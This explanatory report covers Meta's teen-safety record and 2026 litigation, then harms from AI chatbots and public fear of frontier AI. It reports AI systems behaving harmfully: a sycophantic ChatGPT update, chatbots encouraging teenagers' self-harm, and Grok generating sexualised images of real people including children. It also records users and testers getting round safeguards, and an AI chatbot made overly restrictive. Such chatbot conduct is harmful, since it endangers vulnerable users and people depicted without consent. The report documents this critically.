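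The new work Meta paid for seems to have reduced at least one of the problems people were angry about. Allcott, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Trends in the Diffusion of Misinformation on Social Media*, followed 569 websites known for false stories. Interactions with these sites rose on both Facebook and Twitter until the end of 2016, then fell sharply on Facebook but kept rising on Twitter. The ratio of Facebook interactions to Twitter shares dropped by about 60%. Some publishers may have escaped the count by moving to new web addresses, but the continued rise on Twitter suggests that people probably hadn't just lost interest in false news.

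### What the integrity teams could not change

The integrity teams could delete a Russian network without making Facebook less popular. They had much less influence over how Facebook chose what to show people, because those choices affected how much people used the platform.

In 2018 Facebook began to favour posts likely to attract comments and reshares. *The Facebook Files* (2021), a Wall Street Journal series based on internal documents, reports that staff found the change rewarded outrage. They proposed giving less weight to expected reshares. Facebook did so for posts about politics and health, but according to a manager's notes from April 2020, Zuckerberg would not go further if there was "a material tradeoff" with the company's measure of user interactions.

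Court records show that staff also knew about dangers to children. New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites an internal report from 2018 that described autoplay, endless scrolling and trivial notifications as "addictive-like". In June 2019 staff found that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", meaning adults who approach children for sexual purposes. In October 2020 an employee wrote that the People You May Know feature was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the rules. Meta also knew that gentler design might reduce use, since a presentation from May 2020 linked fewer notifications to fewer visits and less time on the app.

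Zuckerberg personally settled at least one such conflict. In 2019 Instagram temporarily banned photo filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. According to a complaint by the Massachusetts attorney general, staff wanted to make the ban permanent, but Zuckerberg overruled them in 2020, citing demand for the filters and a lack of data showing harm. *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) describes Meta documents that do link beauty filters to worse body dissatisfaction.

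The integrity teams were therefore costly to Meta but lacked the power to stop the work. They also lost some of their standing after the 2020 presidential election. That December, a month after the vote, Meta dissolved its Civic Integrity team and moved its members to other groups, saying this would spread their expertise. Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team, took it as a sign that Meta would not invest what was needed to keep Facebook from being dangerous.

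### The Haugen disclosures

Haugen copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to Congress, the financial regulator and the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories about them in September 2021. The most famous document was a 2019 slide that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. It added that for 11 of the 12 issues in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls struggling with the issue said Instagram made it better than said Instagram made it worse. Both sides relied on teenagers' own opinions about what affected them, which cannot establish cause.

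Two weeks after the first story, Instagram paused its plan for a version for children under 13. The pause amounted to abandoning the product, probably because of the outcry, although politicians and child-welfare groups had been attacking the plan for months. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, still defended the idea, arguing that children were already online. The pause did not help children who lied about their age to use the ordinary app. In 2023 the US Surgeon General reported that nearly 40% of children aged 8 to 12 used social media of some kind.

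The documents also show how executives discussed a safety measure. Instagram had tested hiding the number of "likes" on posts because teenagers said the counts made them anxious. In 2020, staff told Zuckerberg that the test had not changed overall well-being. Meta still offered the option to everyone in May 2021, after executives argued that the press and parents would see it as "a strong positive indication that Instagram cares about its users". This seems a clear case of performative safety, though the executives may also have thought that users who disliked the counts should be able to hide them.

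### How research became a liability

In October 2021, soon after Haugen's disclosures, Meta limited which employees could read some internal discussions about safety and elections. It had already begun restricting outsiders in August, when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting data on political advertisements from volunteers. Meta said its agreement with the FTC required it to protect privacy, but an FTC official replied publicly that the agreement did not forbid such research. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists used to see which posts were spreading, and offered approved researchers a replacement that most newsrooms could not use.

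Privacy was a plausible concern, because Cambridge Analytica had obtained its data from a researcher. But the volunteers had agreed to share what they saw, and the FTC's reply makes Meta's legal explanation unconvincing. Public anger about the misuse of personal data had given Meta a respectable reason to make other dangers harder to study.

The evidence of interference with Meta's own researchers is stronger. D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, from October 2025, describes four documents written between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta was already facing lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. In two, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them. A third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers.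 Judge Yvonne Williams noted that the lawyers had used words such as "remove," "block" and "limit."

Communications with a lawyer are normally confidential, but Williams ruled that Meta could not withhold these because there was probable cause to believe the advice had furthered a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She did not find that Meta had committed any such misconduct. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Business groups argued in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2026) that the ruling threatened routine legal advice about reducing the risk of lawsuits. In July 2026, an appeals court refused to overturn the ruling.

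Meta may also have stopped an earlier project because of its results. In Project Mercury, a 2020 study with the survey firm Nielsen, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to a filing by school districts suing Meta, the company then called off further work and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" had tainted the results. One employee compared staying quiet to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) quotes a Meta spokesman as saying that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed.

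That objection has some weight, because people who give up Facebook know they have done so. If they have read for years that it makes people unhappy, they may expect to feel better and say that they do. But a company that wanted to know whether Facebook makes people unhappy could have run a better study.

Meta continued to do some research on teenagers. In August 2022, staff reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use. In a June 2023 presentation, near the end of the period covered by the lawyers' advice, staff acknowledged that teenagers had worse experiences than adults. Both became evidence against the company in New Mexico. A rival that had never done such research would have had no findings to hand over, which is the incentive behind Wagner's "ignorance equilibrium". The school districts' allegations against TikTok, Google and Snapchat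 are less detailed than those against Meta, which may be because those companies behaved better or because they wrote less down.

### Opposite political pressures

Between November 2022 and spring 2023 Meta cut about 21,000 jobs, including some in trust and safety. It was a bad year and investors wanted savings, so Meta cut jobs in most parts of the company and did not protect its safety staff. The safety cuts therefore do not show that it had stopped caring about safety in particular.

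After 2016, many Democrats complained that Meta left up too many false and hateful posts, while many Republicans complained that it removed too many, especially conservative ones. Meta hired outside fact-checkers after the 2016 election and suspended Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In August 2024, Zuckerberg wrote to a Republican congressman that the Biden administration had pressed Meta to remove posts about Covid-19, and that he regretted not speaking out. Trump, who was running for president again, had threatened to have Zuckerberg imprisoned if he interfered in the election.

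On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump's inauguration, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking in the United States and instead let users add notes to misleading posts. Meta also relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and limited automatic searches to the most serious violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but said it would also remove fewer innocent people's posts. Trump told a reporter that Meta was "probably" responding to his threats.

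Meta reported that over the next three months it made about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States as in the previous quarter. It also reported that the share of Facebook views that went to violent or graphic material rose from between 0.06% and 0.07% to about 0.09%, and that bullying rose slightly. These are small shares of an enormous number of views. They may also be too low, since Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness in New Mexico, testified that Meta's enforcement reports measure what the company can detect rather than how common a problem is.

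Whether the old policy counted as caution depends partly on politics. Someone who sees a wrongly deleted post as a serious harm could call the change an improvement. But the timing suggests that Meta adjusted its moderation to suit whoever could punish it. A company that adopts a measure to satisfy one party is unlikely to keep it when the other party returns to power, unless the company has its own reasons to do so.

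Alarm about social media's effects on children was different because Democrats and Republicans shared it. Meta introduced new protections for teenagers in late 2024 and did not loosen its teen protections in January 2025.

### Do the tools for teenagers work?

Instagram launched Teen Accounts in September 2024, the day before a House committee considered a child-safety bill. Users under 18 got private accounts by default, limits on who could message them, silent notifications at night and a reminder to leave the app after 60 minutes. Those under 16 needed a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Meta gave up more by making accounts private, which makes it harder for strangers to find and follow those teenagers, than by adding a reminder that teenagers could dismiss.

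Arturo Béjar tested the tools independently in 2025. From 2009 to 2015 he had led a Meta engineering team responsible for protecting users, and he returned as a well-being consultant from 2019 to 2021. For *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), he worked with several child-safety organisations and Cybersecurity for Democracy, an academic research group. They set up accounts posing as teenagers and adults, and tested each safety feature by using the app as a teenager, or someone trying to harm one, might.

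| Result | Features | Share of the 47 tested |
|---|---|---|
| Worked as described | 8 | 17% |
| Reduced harm, with limitations | 9 | 19% |
| Ineffective or no longer available | 30 | 64% |

Night-time quiet mode worked, as did the requirement that parents approve changes to the settings. But the testers could get around blocks on self-harm searches, and the bullying filters let through phrases that Meta had used as examples when advertising the filters. A feature meant to steer teenagers away from a run of harmful posts never activated.

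Meta said the report misrepresented its tools and how families use them, and that teenagers with the new protections had seen less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. The report's findings and Meta's claim about these results could both be true, because the test gave every feature equal weight. A discontinued tool counted as much against Meta as a broken bullying filter, and eight working features could still provide most of the benefit. Béjar and his partners campaign against Meta, but they described their methods, so others can repeat the test, whereas outsiders cannot check Meta's claim without its data. On this evidence, Teen Accounts gave teenagers some real protection, but much of the program was for show.

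Internal documents reported by NPR in 2024 show that TikTok's 60-minute daily limit for teenagers, which they could bypass with a passcode, reduced their average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok measured the tool's success partly by whether media coverage improved public trust in the company.

### The trials of 2026

Juries began to judge the companies' conduct in 2026. In New Mexico, jurors considered whether Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Meta's head of safety had misled the public about children's safety. In March they found that Meta had broken the state's consumer law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, for a total of $375 million. A day later, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had become hooked on their services as a child.

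Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial in New Mexico without a jury. In August he ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning that they unreasonably interfered with the rights of the whole community. Meta had compared itself to a factory, which a court may order to stop polluting but not to close. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and treated the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, most of it for treatment. According to MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'* (2026), he also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day.

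The experts disagreed about how much of teenagers' distress social media causes. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, used a 2023 survey of New Mexico students to estimate that 21% of those aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health problem would not have had it without social media. He adjusted for other influences recorded in the survey, but it is hard to tell from a survey taken at one time whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use more of it. Meta's experts testified that existing research does not establish that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid thought they had ignored too much of the evidence, including what doctors and teachers saw.

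Many researchers would be less confident than Biedscheid. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population, and experiments suggest small effects. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), adults who left Facebook for four weeks reported an improvement in well-being of about 0.09 standard deviations. That agrees with Project Mercury, but neither study was about teenagers, and the average effect can be small even if a few people are seriously harmed. The 1% of teenage Facebook users in New Mexico who used it most spent at least 290 minutes a day on it.

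Sexual exploitation is easier to trace to the platforms than depression is. State investigators testified that they receive dozens of reports a month about Instagram users blackmailing local victims with intimate images, although the court also found that such blackmailers use Snapchat most. Acting on Meta's 2019 finding about groomers would not have required settling the debate about screen time and depression.

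### The settlement

On 26 August 2026, in the second week of another trial in California, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It admitted no wrongdoing. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms, which were subject to a court's approval:

- Users under 18 get two hours a day by default and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift these limits.
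- Meta must silence their notifications overnight and during school hours.
- Meta must hide the number of likes from them and ban cosmetic-surgery filters.
- Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

Two of these terms are smaller concessions than they appear. Meta's own test found that hiding likes did not change well-being, and staff had asked for the filter ban six years earlier. The time limits are a bigger concession because teenagers can't dismiss them, whereas they can dismiss the reminder in Teen Accounts. However, the settlement still allows endless scrolling.

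An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, which should make it harder for Meta to behave well only while it is being watched. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the auditor's other recommendations are "non-binding". It also quotes Jeff Allen, co-founder of the Integrity Institute, who expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents will struggle to learn whether harm has fallen.

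The limits also have drawbacks for users. To apply them, Meta must estimate every user's age so it can tell children, teenagers and adults apart. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, Greene (2026) argues in *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens* that the agreement harms all internet users.

Part of the settlement addresses the free-riding problem that the chemical industry faced. In a 2024 survey, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day, 57% used TikTok and 50% used Instagram. If only Instagram locks teenagers out at midnight, some will move to a rival. Meta therefore agreed to stricter limits, of one hour a day and no access from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar rules. If they do, Meta would also pay about $5 billion more. The states therefore have a reason to pursue the other companies, and Meta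 has a reason to help the states do so.

The payments look smaller beside Meta's revenue, which Fortune (2026) put at $201 billion for 2025, or about $550 million a day.

| Outcome in 2026 | Amount | Days of Meta's 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico jury, children's safety | $375 million | 0.7 |
| Los Angeles jury, one young woman | $6 million, including YouTube's share | 0.01 |
| New Mexico judge, public nuisance | $567 million | 1 |
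| Settlement with the states, over ten years | $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion | 22 to 31 |
| New Mexico judge, Cambridge Analytica | $25 billion | 45 |

Meta has appealed the Los Angeles verdict and said it would appeal both judges' orders. Thousands of claims by individuals and school districts remain, and they probably worry the company more than any single award. Claims Journal (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the school districts' lawsuits alone could in theory cost the technology companies almost $400 billion. In October Meta settled with a teenager during a trial over depression and eating disorders.

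The $25 billion penalty came that same month, more than eight years after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A jury had found 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders misleading, on subjects including privacy and the company's handling of hate speech and misinformation. New Mexico's lawyer had told the judge that Meta responded only to money and its share price. Meta's shares were trading 2% higher after the ruling, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

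Meta called the case a "tax on speech". The penalty makes it riskier for a company to claim to be safer than it is. But a company can avoid that risk by promising less, as Meta had already done with its moderation policies in January 2025.

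## AI chatbots and harm to their users

State attorneys general soon made the same claims against chatbot makers that they had made against Meta. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

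A chatbot's part in a particular harm is easier to trace than a social network's, because a written record of the conversation often survives for a family or a court to read. The record can't prove that the person would otherwise have been safe, but it makes these cases similar to ordinary product safety cases, where someone can examine the product that failed.

Three episodes caused most of the alarm.

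| | ChatGPT | Character.AI | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Adam Raine, 16, dies on 11 April 2025 | Sewell Setzer, 14, dies on 28 February 2024 | Users make sexualised images of real people from late December 2025 |
| First major lawsuit | 26 August 2025 | 22 October 2024 | 15 January 2026 |
| Wide press coverage | 26 August 2025 | 23 October 2024 | Early January 2026 |
| Early official action | FTC demands information, 11 September 2025 | Texas investigates, 12 December 2024 | British regulator demands an explanation, 5 January 2026 |
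| First response | Promise of parental controls, 26 August 2025 | New safeguards for minors, 22 October 2024 | Image tool for paying users only, 9 January 2026 |
| Largest response | Age prediction, 20 January 2026 | Ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, announced 29 October 2025 | Limits on sexualised images of real people, 14 January 2026 |

### ChatGPT and suicide

Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, talked to ChatGPT about suicide for months before he killed himself. His parents allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the company never ended the conversations or alerted anyone. OpenAI answered in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its safeguards, which its terms forbid. Both accounts could be true. If they are, OpenAI had the data to notice that repeatedly telling him to seek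 help wasn't working.

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. It did not say how long it had known this. On 25 April 2025, two weeks after Raine's death, OpenAI had released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, which it withdrew within days. The company later admitted that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because ordinary users in trials liked it.

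The parental controls became available on 29 September 2025, 34 days after the lawsuit. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the parent can then set quiet hours or switch off features such as voice and image generation. If the system detects signs of acute distress, staff review the conversation and may alert the parent. The controls work only if the parent knows about them and the teenager agrees to link accounts. Within days, Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, got around them in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account. When he tested the alert, it took about a day to arrive.

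OpenAI's age prediction software works without the family's cooperation. It estimates a user's age from clues such as the hours when the account is active, and gives a more restricted ChatGPT to anyone it classifies as a minor. If the estimate is uncertain, it treats the user as under 18.

OpenAI also changed the model. In October 2025 it reported that the latest version gave the response the company wanted in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose the test conversations and defined a good answer, so these figures are weaker evidence than an outside test would be. The company also estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of planning or intending suicide. It had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was over a million people, and even a small failure rate would affect many of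 them.

Families have kept suing. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports a Canadian mother's suit of 11 June, and Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The number of suits is weak evidence of whether the changes worked, because a suit filed in 2026 may concern conversations that took place before the changes. The states, however, claim that some of the present product's guardrails are easy to get around, and Fowler's test supports that claim for the parental controls as they stood at launch.

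### Character.AI's ban

Character.AI offers conversations with invented characters, many modelled on celebrities or cartoons. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google after executives refused, partly over safety, to release a chatbot the two had built. They therefore knew the objections before they started the company. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, became deeply attached to one of the company's characters before his suicide.

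When his mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024, the company announced new safeguards for minors the same day. In December, after two Texas families sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers. These measures did not work well. In September 2025 two child-safety groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, published a test in which adults posed as children. In 50 hours of conversation they counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. Both groups campaign on the issue and decided what counted as harmful, but the result would have been bad even with a much stricter count.

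On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that from 25 November it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. Until then, it would allow them at most two hours a day. The company said that news reports and questions from regulators had influenced the decision. The day before the announcement, two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, so the company may have expected to have to make the change anyway.

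The ban was closer to abandonment than to internal caution, because Character.AI stopped offering teenagers the product instead of making it safe for them. That may have been sensible after a year of failed fixes. The company also gave up some of its users, though the chief executive said minors made up less than 10% of them.

A ban is only as effective as its age check, and the later evidence hardly tests that check. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in a complaint dated 8 January 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows*, 2026). The disturbing conversations in the unredacted version, which the state released in October, dated from 2025. Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour and could not (*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, 2026). That is mildly encouraging, but one journalist's informal attempt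 cannot show how many 14-year-olds still gain access.

The company agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and other families, but it declared bankruptcy in October, too soon to show whether it would have kept the ban. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) mentions both the lawsuits over minors' deaths and serious trouble with revenue. A buyer could acquire the chatbots, and perhaps the users' data, without sharing the previous managers' reasons for caution, so forty attorneys general asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026).

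### Grok's sexualised images

Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, makes the chatbot Grok and had the clearest warnings of the three. Musk also owns X, the social network formerly called Twitter, where Grok replies to users publicly. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that safety staff at X repeatedly told managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. A worker on the image generator saw requests to "undress" someone from spring 2025 onward and estimated that Grok fulfilled about 90% of them. In June, a post on X that drew attention to such requests got more than 27 million views.

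xAI instead dropped a safeguard by the summer, a rule telling staff to skip sexual material when they labelled training data. Its AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at its rivals. Devin Kim, a former engineer, alleges that xAI fired him that September, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports to the European Union assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse images a low risk.

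In December 2025 xAI gave everyone on X Grok's tool for editing pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that between 29 December and 8 January Grok made about 3 million sexualised images, or about three a second, and that 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

Officials reacted within days. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok (Simmons & Simmons, *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*). The European Commission announced its own investigation on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

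X first limited the image tool to paying users, which critics described as charging for abuse. On 14 January it said it would stop Grok's public account from making such images and add further restrictions where the images were illegal. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports the results of tests that Reuters reporters then ran, using clothed photographs of themselves and one another and often telling the chatbot that the person pictured had not consented.

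| Date of test | Prompts | Sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

With so few prompts, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten, so the second result is only weak evidence of improvement. The reporters also found that the flood of images from Grok's public account had stopped. The company had thus fixed the problem much better in public than in private conversations with the chatbot. The law may explain part of this difference. Ofcom's powers over X were clear, but Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) describes limits on what the same law can do about AI chatbots.

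*Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that investigators still found explicit fakes of famous women on Grok's platform five months after the pledge. Some could have been old images that nobody had removed, which would be a failure of moderation rather than of the new restrictions. In July the British MP Jess Asato, a target of such images, asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) includes the company's reply that it acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

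By early December 2026 neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had reached a decision, though a new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools had just taken effect. The investigations were slow, but they did produce one clear fix. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that Ofcom staff found some pornography on X was open to users who had not proved their age, and told the company, which fixed the fault immediately. The fault had little to do with Grok, but it was specific and hard for X to dispute.

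### Who made the companies act?

Average daily downloads of xAI's Grok rose by 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same period in December, and the app climbed into Apple's top ten. Siddiqui and colleagues connect the rise to the attention the controversy brought. Buyers of CT scanners had feared for their own patients, whereas most of the people Grok harmed were not its users. As with pedestrians under a drone, the company had little commercial reason to protect them.

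Although staff had the best information, they had the least power. Outsiders saw no change from their warnings until after the scandal, when xAI began advertising for more safety employees.

Apple had more power than either. Three senators publicly urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, and Apple privately threatened to remove Grok. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple rejected xAI's first attempt at a fix and accepted a second. In the letter quoted by MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* (2026), Apple told the senators that X had "substantially resolved its violations" while Grok had not. Many officials were pressing xAI that January, so nobody can say which of them produced the first fix. The additional changes are easier to credit to Apple, because xAI had already submitted the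 changes it was willing to make. Still, Apple's standards were not strict. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" on 22 January and noted that the App Store listed it as suitable from age 13.

The lawsuit against OpenAI and the coverage came on the same day, so their effects are hard to separate. OpenAI also promised parental controls that day, so the FTC's demand for information, which came 16 days later, cannot have prompted the promise. Regulators had more time to influence the age check. At Character.AI, one lawsuit produced only small changes, and the ban took another year of lawsuits, critical tests and political pressure.

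The Reuters reporters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every one. The companies behind them had put limits on sexualised pictures of real people before this scandal, and their users avoided the harm. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was careful about images in advance but tightened its protections for suicidal teenagers only after a family sued.

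The risk of losing customers probably explains some of that difference. A company loses few customers it wants when its chatbot refuses to undress a stranger in a photo, but cutting off long, intimate conversations removes part of what keeps people coming back. The suicide problem is also technically harder, because the danger builds up over weeks, possibly without a single alarming message.

### Legal defence and overreach

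Sceptics think measures like these exist mainly to protect the company in court. The timing of the measures supports this view, and so does the way companies use them afterwards. When the eight states sued, OpenAI answered that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers (Stanciuc, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, 2026). *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for legal duties instead of voluntary commitments.

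A measure adopted for legal defense can still be useful, but the motive affects which measures a company will prefer. Parental controls help a defendant because the company can say that the tools were available and the family did not use them. Age prediction is harder to dismiss as a legal defense, because it applies by default and annoys paying adults whenever the software mistakes them for children.

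The opposite complaint is that the measures overreach. An adult whom OpenAI's software takes for a teenager has to send a selfie or an identity document to get the full product back. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded in September 2025 that this compromised adults' privacy but called it a worthwhile trade-off. On 14 October, seven weeks after the Raine lawsuit, he wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, which made it less useful to many people without such problems. He said that with new tools the company could now safely relax most of the restrictions. That was a reasonable correction if the tools worked, but otherwise the extra caution had lasted less than two months.

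Some people may also lose a source of help. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 3% said without being asked that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The students were adults who had chosen to keep using Replika and were judging its effect on themselves, so the study cannot show that chatbots prevent more suicides than they encourage. But it is a reason not to assume that cutting people off is harmless. When Character.AI announced the ban, it apologised to its teenage users, said most of them had followed its rules, and offered them other features, such as making videos and stories.

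Musk also made the overreach argument about Grok, and accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship. His case was weaker than the other two companies' because Ofcom was asking X to keep illegal images away from people in Britain, and ChatGPT and Gemini had refused users' requests for such images while remaining more popular than Grok.

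## Frontier AI and the fear of catastrophe

The lawsuits over chatbots concern people who have already been harmed. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, make the most capable general-purpose models. They also face public fear of a disaster that has not happened, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping somebody release a deadly virus. Nobody can win damages for a future catastrophe, and customers can't tell whether a company has made one less likely, so lawsuits and customer choice are weak ways for public alarm to influence these developers. Even so, the companies' conduct changed a great deal in 2026, when Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause and, six months later, OpenAI kept its own promise to do so.

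### What the polls show

According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned in September 2026 that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. In an AP-NORC poll the same month, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 76% of Democrats thought it was too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans.

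The wording of a question can change such figures a lot. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, therefore compared five surveys of randomly recruited people. In all five, more Americans were negative about AI than positive. In Pew's surveys, people who were more concerned than excited outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026.

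Most of that change had happened by 2025, however. The figures for 2026 are high but nearly flat. The table combines Roser's and Quinnipiac's figures with the February figure from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

| View of US adults | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
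| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| AI is developing too fast (Pew, then AP-NORC) | 63% (February 2026) | 64% (September 2026) |

The last row compares two pollsters who gave respondents different answer choices, so it is only a rough guide. But the companies took most of the actions described below between February and September, when general fear hardly changed. That fear may have influenced them as a constant pressure, but it can't easily explain why they acted when they did.

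Fear of extinction from AI has grown mainly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45%.

Few people vote on this fear. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Americans put up much more resistance to the data centres that AI runs on. In one survey, 65% opposed having one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water and noise (The Star, *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them*, 2026). In 2025, 48 projects worth over $150 billion were blocked or delayed (Axios, *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers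 hate them*). This anger costs the companies money, but a company can respond to it by getting a better power contract, without changing its models.

A few people have turned to violence. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's house. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, reports that the man accused of the attack had a manifesto warning that AI would drive humanity extinct. As with the death threats against virologists, an attack like this gives a company reasons to hire guards and say less in public, but no reason to test its models better.

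The alarm is also not global. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled.

### How a safety framework works

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House, including a promise to have people inside and outside the company test new models for dangers before release. The commitments did not specify what a company should do if a test found a danger.

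A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar.

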